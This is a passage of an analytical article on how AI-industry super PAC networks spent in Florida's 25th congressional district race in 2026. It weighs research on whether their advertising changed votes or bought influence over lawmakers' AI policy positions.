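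Ads from August could still have helped in November if voters remembered them, but the networks had bought them to win primaries. Most party members who vote in a primary support their party's nominee in the fall anyway. Singer needed independents, and mailers to reliable Republican voters would have reached few of them.

### Did either network spend again?

Defending Our Values almost certainly stopped spending on the race after the primary. Transformer's 1 December total for the group's spending on the race was only about $59,000 higher than what the group had reported by 5 August. Probably little or none of that difference went to the general election, since the primary was still two weeks away on 5 August and some of the money paid for another mailer against Franzese.

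Late filing is unlikely to explain this, because a large purchase in September or October would have appeared in the 24- and 48-hour reports well before December. Only ads that first ran in the last hours before the election could be missing from those reports.

The committee did not attack Moskowitz either. Transformer's page lists ten candidates it supported or opposed in 2026, and Moskowitz is not among them. The amounts listed for those ten account for all $7.88 million of its independent expenditures.

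Think Big had also all but finished before the primary. Less than $10,000 of its December total for Moskowitz came after 11 August.

In the fall, Leading the Future added Building the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor data centers. It started running ads in mid-October and spent $2.5 million, according to Citation Needed. Some of that went to Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. There is no sign that the committee spent anything in Florida's 25th district. Citation Needed's tally shows that the network spent nothing against Republicans nationwide, which rules out a campaign against Singer by any of its super PACs.

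These records cover only ads that call for a candidate's election or defeat. If either network's nonprofit had mailed a leaflet praising a candidate's stand on AI without asking anyone to vote for him, the totals would not include the cost. Nothing suggests that either did this in the district.

### Why they might have stayed out

Neither network appears to have explained its absence. What follows is guesswork.

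Money alone doesn't explain it. Defending Our Values had $632,871 in the bank on 30 September, about twice its balance at the end of June but less than half of what it had spent on the Republican primary. Leading the Future had far more. Citation Needed puts the Leading the Future network's fundraising at $80.8 million and its election spending at $37.3 million.

The most likely reason is that a super PAC gets less for its money in a general election. Fewer than 38,000 people voted in the Republican primary, and a House race in November usually draws several times as many voters as both primaries together. Most of those voters already know which party they will vote for. Fundraising groups from both national parties had also planned to spend heavily in the district, so another few hundred thousand dollars would have added little to the total.

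The networks may also have seen little to gain from defeating each other's candidate. Moskowitz had taken no clear position on AI that Public First could have attacked, and Singer had given Leading the Future no reason to fear him. Attacking either candidate would also have risked antagonizing a future member of Congress.

Republicans were heading for a bad year by the fall, which gave Defending Our Values another reason to hold back. The person who described the group's plans in July had said it saw the seat as important to keeping the Republican majority. That argument weakened as the majority became harder to save.

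### Trump, Israel and taxes

President Trump endorsed Singer on 1 September, calling him an "America First Patriot", WLRN reported. The next day Trump endorsed Casey Askar, the Republican in the neighboring 22nd district, in nearly the same words, according to WLRN's *President Trump endorses Republican congressional candidate Casey Askar for Florida's 22nd district* (2026). Neither message, as quoted, mentioned AI, and the endorsements look like a party leader's routine support for nominees in close races.

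Trump's support carried both benefits and risks in the 25th, which had voted for him in 2024 and for Joe Biden in 2020. Moskowitz aimed his first television ad at voters who might cross party lines. It was about the school safety law he had helped pass in the Florida legislature after a gunman killed 17 people in 2018 at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, which he had attended. A Republican governor signed the law, which raised the age for buying a gun from 18 to 21 and created a three-day waiting period. WLRN's *In battleground FL-25, Rep. Jared Moskowitz kicks off TV ad* (2026) noted that the Cook Political Report counted the race as one of only 21 truly competitive races in the country.

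Israel was probably the most prominent subject of the campaign. Both candidates are Jewish, like many of the district's residents, and both presented themselves as strong supporters of Israel. That made it hard for Singer to attack Moskowitz's position, so he attacked the Democratic Party instead. "He's in the wrong party," Singer told the Jewish news service JNS at the end of August, pointing to anti-Israel socialists among Democrats and a recent vote on cutting off military aid. Moskowitz had been in the minority of Democrats who voted to continue the aid.

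The Republican Jewish Coalition endorsed Singer. In *RJC Proudly Endorses Scott Singer for Congress in FL-25*, its chairman, Norm Coleman, called the district the party's only chance that year to add a Jewish Republican to Congress.

The candidates met on 20 October at Congregation B'nai Israel, a synagogue in Boca Raton, for a forum with Anthony Man, a political reporter for the Sun Sentinel. Gillespie and Bustos (2026), in *Key takeaways from congressional forum*, called it high-stakes. Some Jewish voters had criticized Moskowitz for voting to keep Ilhan Omar, a Democratic critic of Israel, on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He replied that his record was public and told the audience to listen to the antisemites who were "trying to come after me every single solitary day". The other main subject was the economy, according to Solache (2026), in *Moskowitz, Singer discuss Israel, economy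 in Boca Raton congressional forum*.

On the economy, Singer ran on his record as mayor. In WJNO's *CD 25* (2026), a radio profile from early October, he said he had cut the city's tax rate seven times in a row and reduced permitting time by more than 60 percent. Moskowitz did not respond to the station's interview requests.

Singer also told the station that Moskowitz had "voted for the biggest tax hike in American history". He was probably referring to Moskowitz's May 2025 vote against the Republican budget bill, which then contained both tax cuts and the ban on enforcing state AI laws. That vote was the one in Moskowitz's record most relevant to the networks' dispute, but Singer used it to talk about taxes.

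AI seems to have played little part in the race. It was not the subject of Moskowitz's first television ad or a main topic at the forum, and Singer still campaigned mainly on taxes, borders, defense and government waste. A voter who followed the race in the local news could easily have missed that two AI super PAC networks had helped to choose the candidates.

### Very little polling

The public had few polls of the race. Decision Desk HQ's *G2026 Florida US House 25* (2026), a forecast page from a company that counts and projects election results, shows Moskowitz leading Singer by 43 percent to 33. It also shows Oliver Larkin leading Singer by 45 to 33, so the figures must predate Larkin's loss in the Democratic primary. Both leads match those in the early May polls that the Democratic candidates had argued over. Moskowitz's poll came from his own pollster.

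Decision Desk HQ gave polls only 2 percent of the weight in its forecast. It gave prediction markets 25 percent and what it calls fundamentals, such as the district's past votes, incumbency and fundraising, 73 percent. The low weight on polls makes sense if the only polls were months old and one of them came from a candidate.

Moskowitz won by about 5 points, half his lead in the May poll. A quarter of respondents in that poll had chosen neither man, and many of them may have been Republicans who did not yet know who their nominee would be.

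### The result

Moskowitz won on 3 November with around 51.5 percent of the vote to Singer's 46.4 percent, according to a Miami Herald story carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish Democrat Jared Moskowitz wins Florida congressional seat*. These figures are from the morning after the election, so the certified shares may differ slightly. The remaining 2 percent or so, too little to change the result, went to the Libertarian, Peter Jassenoff, and the write-in candidate.

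"This district was re-drawn to defeat me," Moskowitz said that night. "Voters had other plans."

His margin was almost the same as Biden's in 2020 and about 14 points better for Democrats than the presidential result in 2024. His personal appeal may explain part of this, since he already represented nearly half of the district's residents in Congress.

The results in the other redrawn seats suggest that most of the swing had little to do with him. Gainor (2026) reported in *3 GOP-targeted Florida districts projected blue; Republican Moody wins Senate race* that CNN also projected Democratic wins on election night in the 14th district, in Tampa, and the 22nd. The new map had put four Democratic seats at risk, and the story reported projected Democratic wins in all of them except the 9th.

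The 22nd is the most useful comparison because it is next door and votes similarly. Trump carried it by 55 to 44 percent in 2024, and Biden by 51 to 48 four years earlier, which makes it about two points more Republican than the 25th. WLRN's *Florida's 22 Congressional District race rated 'Toss Up'* (2026) reported that Cook moved the race from leaning Republican to toss-up in late September. Pia Dandiya, the Democrat there, won even though she was not a sitting member of Congress. Defending Our Values spent nothing in either the 22nd or the 14th.

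The swing was limited in Florida, where Republican Senator Ashley Moody won the statewide race that night. Public First Action had featured her in its July advertising.

Nationally, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Republicans would have been far from a House majority even if Singer had won Florida's 25th.

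### AI policy since the election

In his victory statement, Moskowitz promised to be independent of both extremes and to keep fighting antisemitism. The parts the Herald published do not mention AI, and he does not appear to have taken a position on preemption or safety rules for AI developers in the month since. Neither network seems to have commented publicly on his win.

Their silence about this race contrasts with the attention AI is getting from the incoming Congress. Lau and colleagues describe many investigations that Democratic lawmakers have promised into AI companies, chip exports, data centers and the White House's ties to the technology industry. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed on them.

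Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. This is compatible with voters being worried about AI, because someone can worry about it and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway, especially where the candidates have not said how they differ on it. Voters had a more direct choice on the ballot measures, and they passed more than 30 that restrict data centers.

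Hashim also thinks strong federal AI legislation is now much more likely. If so, Moskowitz will probably have to vote on how far a federal law should override state laws, a question he has said little about. He has been in the minority for both of his terms and will join the majority for the first time on 3 January 2027.

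## Whether the money changed votes or bought influence

The AI networks' money could have changed who won, or what the winner and other politicians do about AI. A group can fail at one and succeed at the other. Research on advertising gives a fair idea of how many votes the money could have changed. There is less evidence on influence, and it consists mostly of what people on each side believe.

### How much campaign advertising persuades

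In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 field experiments. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends mail to a random group of voters, and researchers compare their votes with those of voters outside the group. In general elections, contact within two months of election day raised a candidate's share by 0.13 percentage points on average, or about one voter in 800, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Earlier contact often seemed to work when researchers measured the effect right away, but the effect had faded by election day.

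Their explanation is that most voters in a general election choose by party. By the fall, most know which party they prefer and have heard the main arguments, so another mailer gives them little reason to switch. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party and many voters know almost nothing about them, so they may choose based mostly on a familiar name or a single accusation.

Television ads follow a similar pattern. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers more than 4,500 general-election races from 2000 to 2018. It compares neighboring counties in the same state but different television markets, where similar voters see different numbers of ads. An advantage of 100 airings added about 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points to a presidential candidate's vote share and 0.08 to 0.09 points to a House candidate's. The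 ads worked mainly by persuading voters and had little effect on which party's voters turned out.

The same study found that ads aired in the summer had no effect on November results. Both networks did nearly all their advertising in the 25th district before the August primaries, so it probably had no direct effect on the vote between Jared Moskowitz and Scott Singer. If the money changed the November result, it probably did so by helping to choose the nominees.

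*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested whether some kinds of ads work much better than others. During the 2016 presidential campaign, the researchers randomly assigned 34,000 people to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad. Across 59 experiments, the campaign ads moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attack ads were about as effective as positive ones, and super PACs' ads were about as effective as the campaigns' own.

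Most of those ads were about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whom nearly everyone already knew, and the voting question was about the general election. That makes them a poor guide to a contest between Singer and George Moraitis. Coppock also said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that small effects could decide a close election and that television helps candidates become better known.

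### The evidence from primaries

The data give only weak support to the argument that ads work better in primaries. Kalla and Broockman found only seven estimates from primaries. They average 4.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero. Individual results range from 0.4 points for recorded phone calls to 42 points for in-person visits by the candidate. The most useful estimate for Florida comes from an experiment with mail, the only medium that Defending Our Values is known to have used there. It found an effect of 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.2.

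*Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) uses far more data, from over 800,000 survey respondents between 2000 and 2016. Candidates choose where to advertise, which makes it hard to tell whether ads raise support or follow it. Bird and Peress therefore studied people who saw ads aimed at another state that was about to vote, because their television market extended into that state.

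The study measured advertising in gross rating points. A thousand points means the average person saw ten ads. In an evenly matched two-way race, a thousand points of positive ads added 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points to a candidate's share, and the same amount of attack ads added 0.4 to 4.1. These effects are no larger than those other researchers have found in presidential general elections, which counts against the idea that primary voters are easy to move because they lack party labels to guide them. But House primary candidates get much less news coverage than presidential candidates, so their ads have less to compete with.

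Barton (2026), in *Illinois' Democratic Primaries*, draws on three decades of congressional primaries to argue that outside groups can spend most efficiently in primaries because turnout is low and name recognition is valuable. However, Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) counted $46 million in super PAC spending on New York City's 2025 primaries and found that most of the groups' heavily funded efforts in competitive races failed.

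Bird and Peress also found that candidates who were low in the polls usually gained support when a rival attacked them, which is a reason to doubt that the attacks on Dan Franzese worked. In a race with several candidates, an attack can lower voters' opinion of its target, but it also suggests that the target is a serious contender. Something similar may have happened in New York, where heavy advertising for and against Alex Bores seemed mainly to make him better known, according to Michigan Public.

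Franzese had 9 percent in his own May poll and won 25.6 percent in August. The attacks may have contributed to that rise, though the $1.5 million his campaign had to spend is a simpler explanation. In the presidential primaries, the candidates who paid for attacks usually gained too, but Singer did not pay for these. He may have benefited more from the mailers that seem to have both praised him and attacked Franzese. According to Bird and Peress, Hewitt et al. (2024) analyzed campaigns' own tests of their ads and found some evidence that ads contrasting two candidates work better than others.

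### How many votes the money would have had to move

If Singer and Moraitis would have tied without the super PAC's money, the money accounts for Singer's entire 1,512-vote lead. The number of votes it had to move depends on where they came from.

| Source of Singer's extra votes | Votes moved | Share of the 37,885 cast |
|---|---|---|
| Moraitis only | 756 | 2.0% |
| All four rivals, in proportion to their votes | about 1,080 | 2.9% |
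| Franzese, Joe Kaufman and Raven Harrison only | 1,512 | 4.0% |

Each voter who switched from Moraitis, Singer's closest rival, to Singer changed the margin by two votes. If the ads only brought out people who would otherwise have stayed home, they had to produce 1,512 new Singer voters, about one in eight of his total, to change the result.

The attacks on Franzese were less able to give Singer a lead over Moraitis, because Moraitis could also gain the voters they drove away. If Singer gained three of those voters for every one Moraitis gained, the attacks had to drive away 3,024 people, nearly a quarter of the support Franzese would otherwise have had. If they gained equally, the attacks could not have produced any lead.

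The money therefore needed to raise Singer's share by about 2 to 4 points. The 1.4-point effect from the mail experiment, applied to the whole electorate, comes to about 530 votes, which is too few. The top of that experiment's confidence interval, 2.2 points, is just enough if every vote came from Moraitis. The 4.5-point average for primaries comes to about 1,700 votes, which is enough in every row of the table, but it is the least certain estimate. Each figure assumes the ads reached everyone who voted. If they reached only half, the effect on those people had to be twice as large to produce the same number of votes.

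Bird and Peress' model allows a closer calculation for a five-way race. It gives each candidate a score, *u*, which advertising raises, and sets the candidate's share of the vote at *e^u* divided by the sum of *e^u* for all the candidates. The ratio between two candidates' votes depends only on the difference between their scores, so Singer's lead over Moraitis corresponds to a difference of ln(11,896 ÷ 10,384), or 0.136. In an evenly matched two-way race, adding 0.136 to one candidate's score would raise that candidate's share of the vote by 3.4 points.

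A thousand rating points of positive ads adds between 0.068 and 0.120 to a candidate's score in this model. Erasing a gap of 0.136 would take roughly 1,100 to 2,000 points, or 11 to 20 ads for the average person. This corresponds to the middle row of the table, because a candidate in the model gains votes from all the rivals in proportion. That is a lot of advertising, since most presidential primary candidates in the study bought fewer than a thousand points in the average market. FEC reports give the cost of ads but not their rating points, so it is unclear whether Defending Our Values bought enough to erase the gap.

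Comparing costs makes it more plausible that the money decided the nomination. If the super PAC's $1.6 million produced the whole lead, it paid between about $1,060 and $2,110 for each vote it moved. Sides and colleagues estimate that television ads cost about $365 per vote in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. Even at five times the Senate cost per vote, the Florida money could have decided the nomination. But a Senate candidate's ads can win votes across a whole state, while most people who see a television ad in South Florida could not vote in this primary.

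Defending Our Values could plausibly have decided the Republican nomination, but nobody can show that it did. To decide it, the group's spending would have needed an effect near the upper end of what the more precise studies have found. But the super PAC spent more than any of Singer's rivals had available, and many voters probably knew little about the candidates. Without its help, Singer might have lent his campaign more money, or another group might have supported him.

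The super PAC could have measured its effect by leaving randomly chosen precincts off its mailing list. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a similar experiment with digital ads, which people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the vote. The experiment took place in a general election, but it is still useful evidence about Think Big's digital ads for Moskowitz. His 27-point win over Oliver Larkin was far larger than any effect one would expect from these studies.

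### Ads that leave out AI

AI's unpopularity gives AI super PACs an obvious reason to advertise about other subjects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* cites polling in which 26 percent of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones. Leaving AI out probably doesn't make the ads much less effective, since Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that different kinds of ads had similar effects.

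Voters can still learn something useful from such an ad, such as that Singer cut taxes as mayor, if that is true. They would not learn why an AI group was paying to tell them. Federal law requires most campaign ads to name the committee that paid for them, but the names "Think Big" and "Defending Our Values" do not indicate a connection to AI. Voters could have looked up the committees' filings, but these would not have shown how Moskowitz or Singer would vote on preemption.

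This makes it hard to interpret the result as a verdict on AI policy, and it leaves voters with no promise to hold the winner to. If Moskowitz told Leading the Future what he thought about AI, the people who elected him don't know what he said. Other politicians are better informed than voters, because they or their staff are likely to know who paid for an ad, whatever its subject.

### The case that the money buys access

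The political scientists Kenkel and Meisels write that most studies find outside spending has limited effects on congressional races, which raises the question of why groups spend so much. Cox, who studies super PACs, argues that their influence goes beyond vote share. They may also affect who runs, what positions candidates take and how much others spend.

The money may buy access to lawmakers. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the role of money in politics, said the two networks "agree money gets you in the room", Insurance Journal reported. Michael Beckel, Sullivan's colleague, told NPR that such spending shapes who is involved when Congress writes laws. On this view, Think Big's support for Moskowitz made sense even if he was going to win anyway. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, said that interest groups in general want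 access to the people they expect to be elected.

The claim that money buys access is weaker than the claim that it changes votes, because a member of Congress can take a donor's call and then vote the other way. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, made the stronger claim, telling The Texas Tribune that the AI groups' efforts "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". He may turn out to be right, but Congress has voted too little on AI to justify "certainly".

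The companies can also reach lawmakers through lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to Issue One. If AI companies get many meetings with lawmakers next year, lobbying could explain those meetings just as well as election spending.

### The case that it scares lawmakers

A super PAC may also influence politicians it never spends money on. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants to abolish super PACs, argues in *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) that the AI industry is copying the cryptocurrency industry, which used its money in 2024 to "discipline" lawmakers and candidates. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side in New York would use its victory as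 "sort of a threat" to other candidates.

The threat is credible partly because few others can match the money. According to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026), only the two parties' main super PACs can really compete with the largest industry and pro-Israel groups, and they rarely spend large sums in primaries. A member of Congress who angers one of these groups may have to face it in a primary with little help from the party.

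New York fits this argument poorly, because the better-funded of the two networks backed Bores and he lost to a candidate with the same AI policies. A legislator could conclude that supporting AI regulation is politically dangerous, or that it attracts a lot of money.

Florida's 25th district offers even less support, since Franzese, the only target there, had no known position on AI to be punished for.

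### The networks' reply

Both networks say they look for candidates who already agree with them. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, told Axios in July that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Public First's allies similarly described Singer as a future advocate for taking on Big Tech. If this is right, the money can matter without changing any candidate's mind, by winning votes for candidates who already agree with the network.

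Leading the Future may aim to do more than support candidates who already agree with it. On its website, as quoted by Public Citizen, the network describes its intention as "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates". Identifying such candidates is consistent with supporting people who already agree, but "growing" them could mean helping them win higher office or encouraging views they do not yet hold.

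The reply is also weaker in the 25th district, where neither nominee had a clear public record on AI. The networks could support their case by publishing, with dates, anything Moskowitz and Singer told them in private.

Candidates deny that the support affects them. When both networks backed Byron Donalds for governor, his spokesman said he "answers to no one but the people of Florida". Such denials are weak evidence either way, because a candidate influenced by the money would also make them.

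### What win rates can show

Both networks have a reason to advertise their records, because a network that usually wins will seem more useful to its friends and more dangerous to its enemies. But a win rate depends on what counts as a win. In the 25th district, Leading the Future supported one candidate, who won both of his elections. Public First's candidate won his primary and lost in November. Its record there is zero wins out of one if only seats count, one out of two if each election counts, and two out of three if Franzese's defeat also counts as a win.

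The national results also look different when measured by dollars instead of candidates. By Citation Needed's tally, Public First's network spent $13.2 million of its recorded $23.3 million supporting Bores. Support for Bores and Singer, who both lost, made up about 60 percent of the network's spending. Leading the Future spent about 22 percent of its $37.3 million opposing Bores, which looks like a success by this measure even though it gained little on policy.

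Writing in Transformer after the election, Hashim nonetheless judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well. That judgment is consistent with the dollar figures, because one expensive loss can outweigh many cheaper wins. It is still a reason to doubt that Leading the Future's money has made supporting AI safeguards politically dangerous.

High win rates would be weak evidence that the spending worked. If a network supported 20 candidates who each had a 90 percent chance of winning, on average 18 would win even if its ads had no effect. Goodliffe and Herrnson found that candidates' characteristics and the electoral context influence where super PACs spend, so the candidates they support are not a random sample. The Democratic landslide further distorts the November results, because about three-quarters of Public First's spending as of early July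 had gone to supporting Democrats, compared with 29 percent of Leading the Future's.

A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with what forecasters expected before the network started spending. Moskowitz beat expectations in November by winning a toss-up seat by 5 points, but Pia Dandiya also beat expectations in a neighboring district.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

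If the networks are only choosing candidates who agree with them, those candidates should have held their positions before the money arrived and kept them afterward. Dated questionnaires and earlier votes could show this. If the money buys access, lawmakers' calendars should show more meetings with the networks and their donors than with similar groups that spent nothing, after accounting for differences in lobbying.

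Deterrence is the hardest to detect because it consists of things politicians don't do. The best evidence would come from members who received no money and faced no attacks. If several of them dropped AI bills or withdrew as co-sponsors soon after Bores lost, and had no other obvious reason to, that would support White's account. Former staff might also say what their bosses had feared.

Votes on which a member's party and a network disagree will be the most informative. If most Democrats oppose a bill overriding a wide range of state AI laws and Moskowitz votes for it, that would fit the claim that Leading the Future influenced him, but he might have held the same view before August without saying so. A vote against the bill would not prove that the network had no access to him.

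Researchers would learn more by comparing all 16 Democrats Think Big supported with similar Democrats it did not support than by examining any one vote. They would still need to know what the members thought about AI before Think Big supported them.
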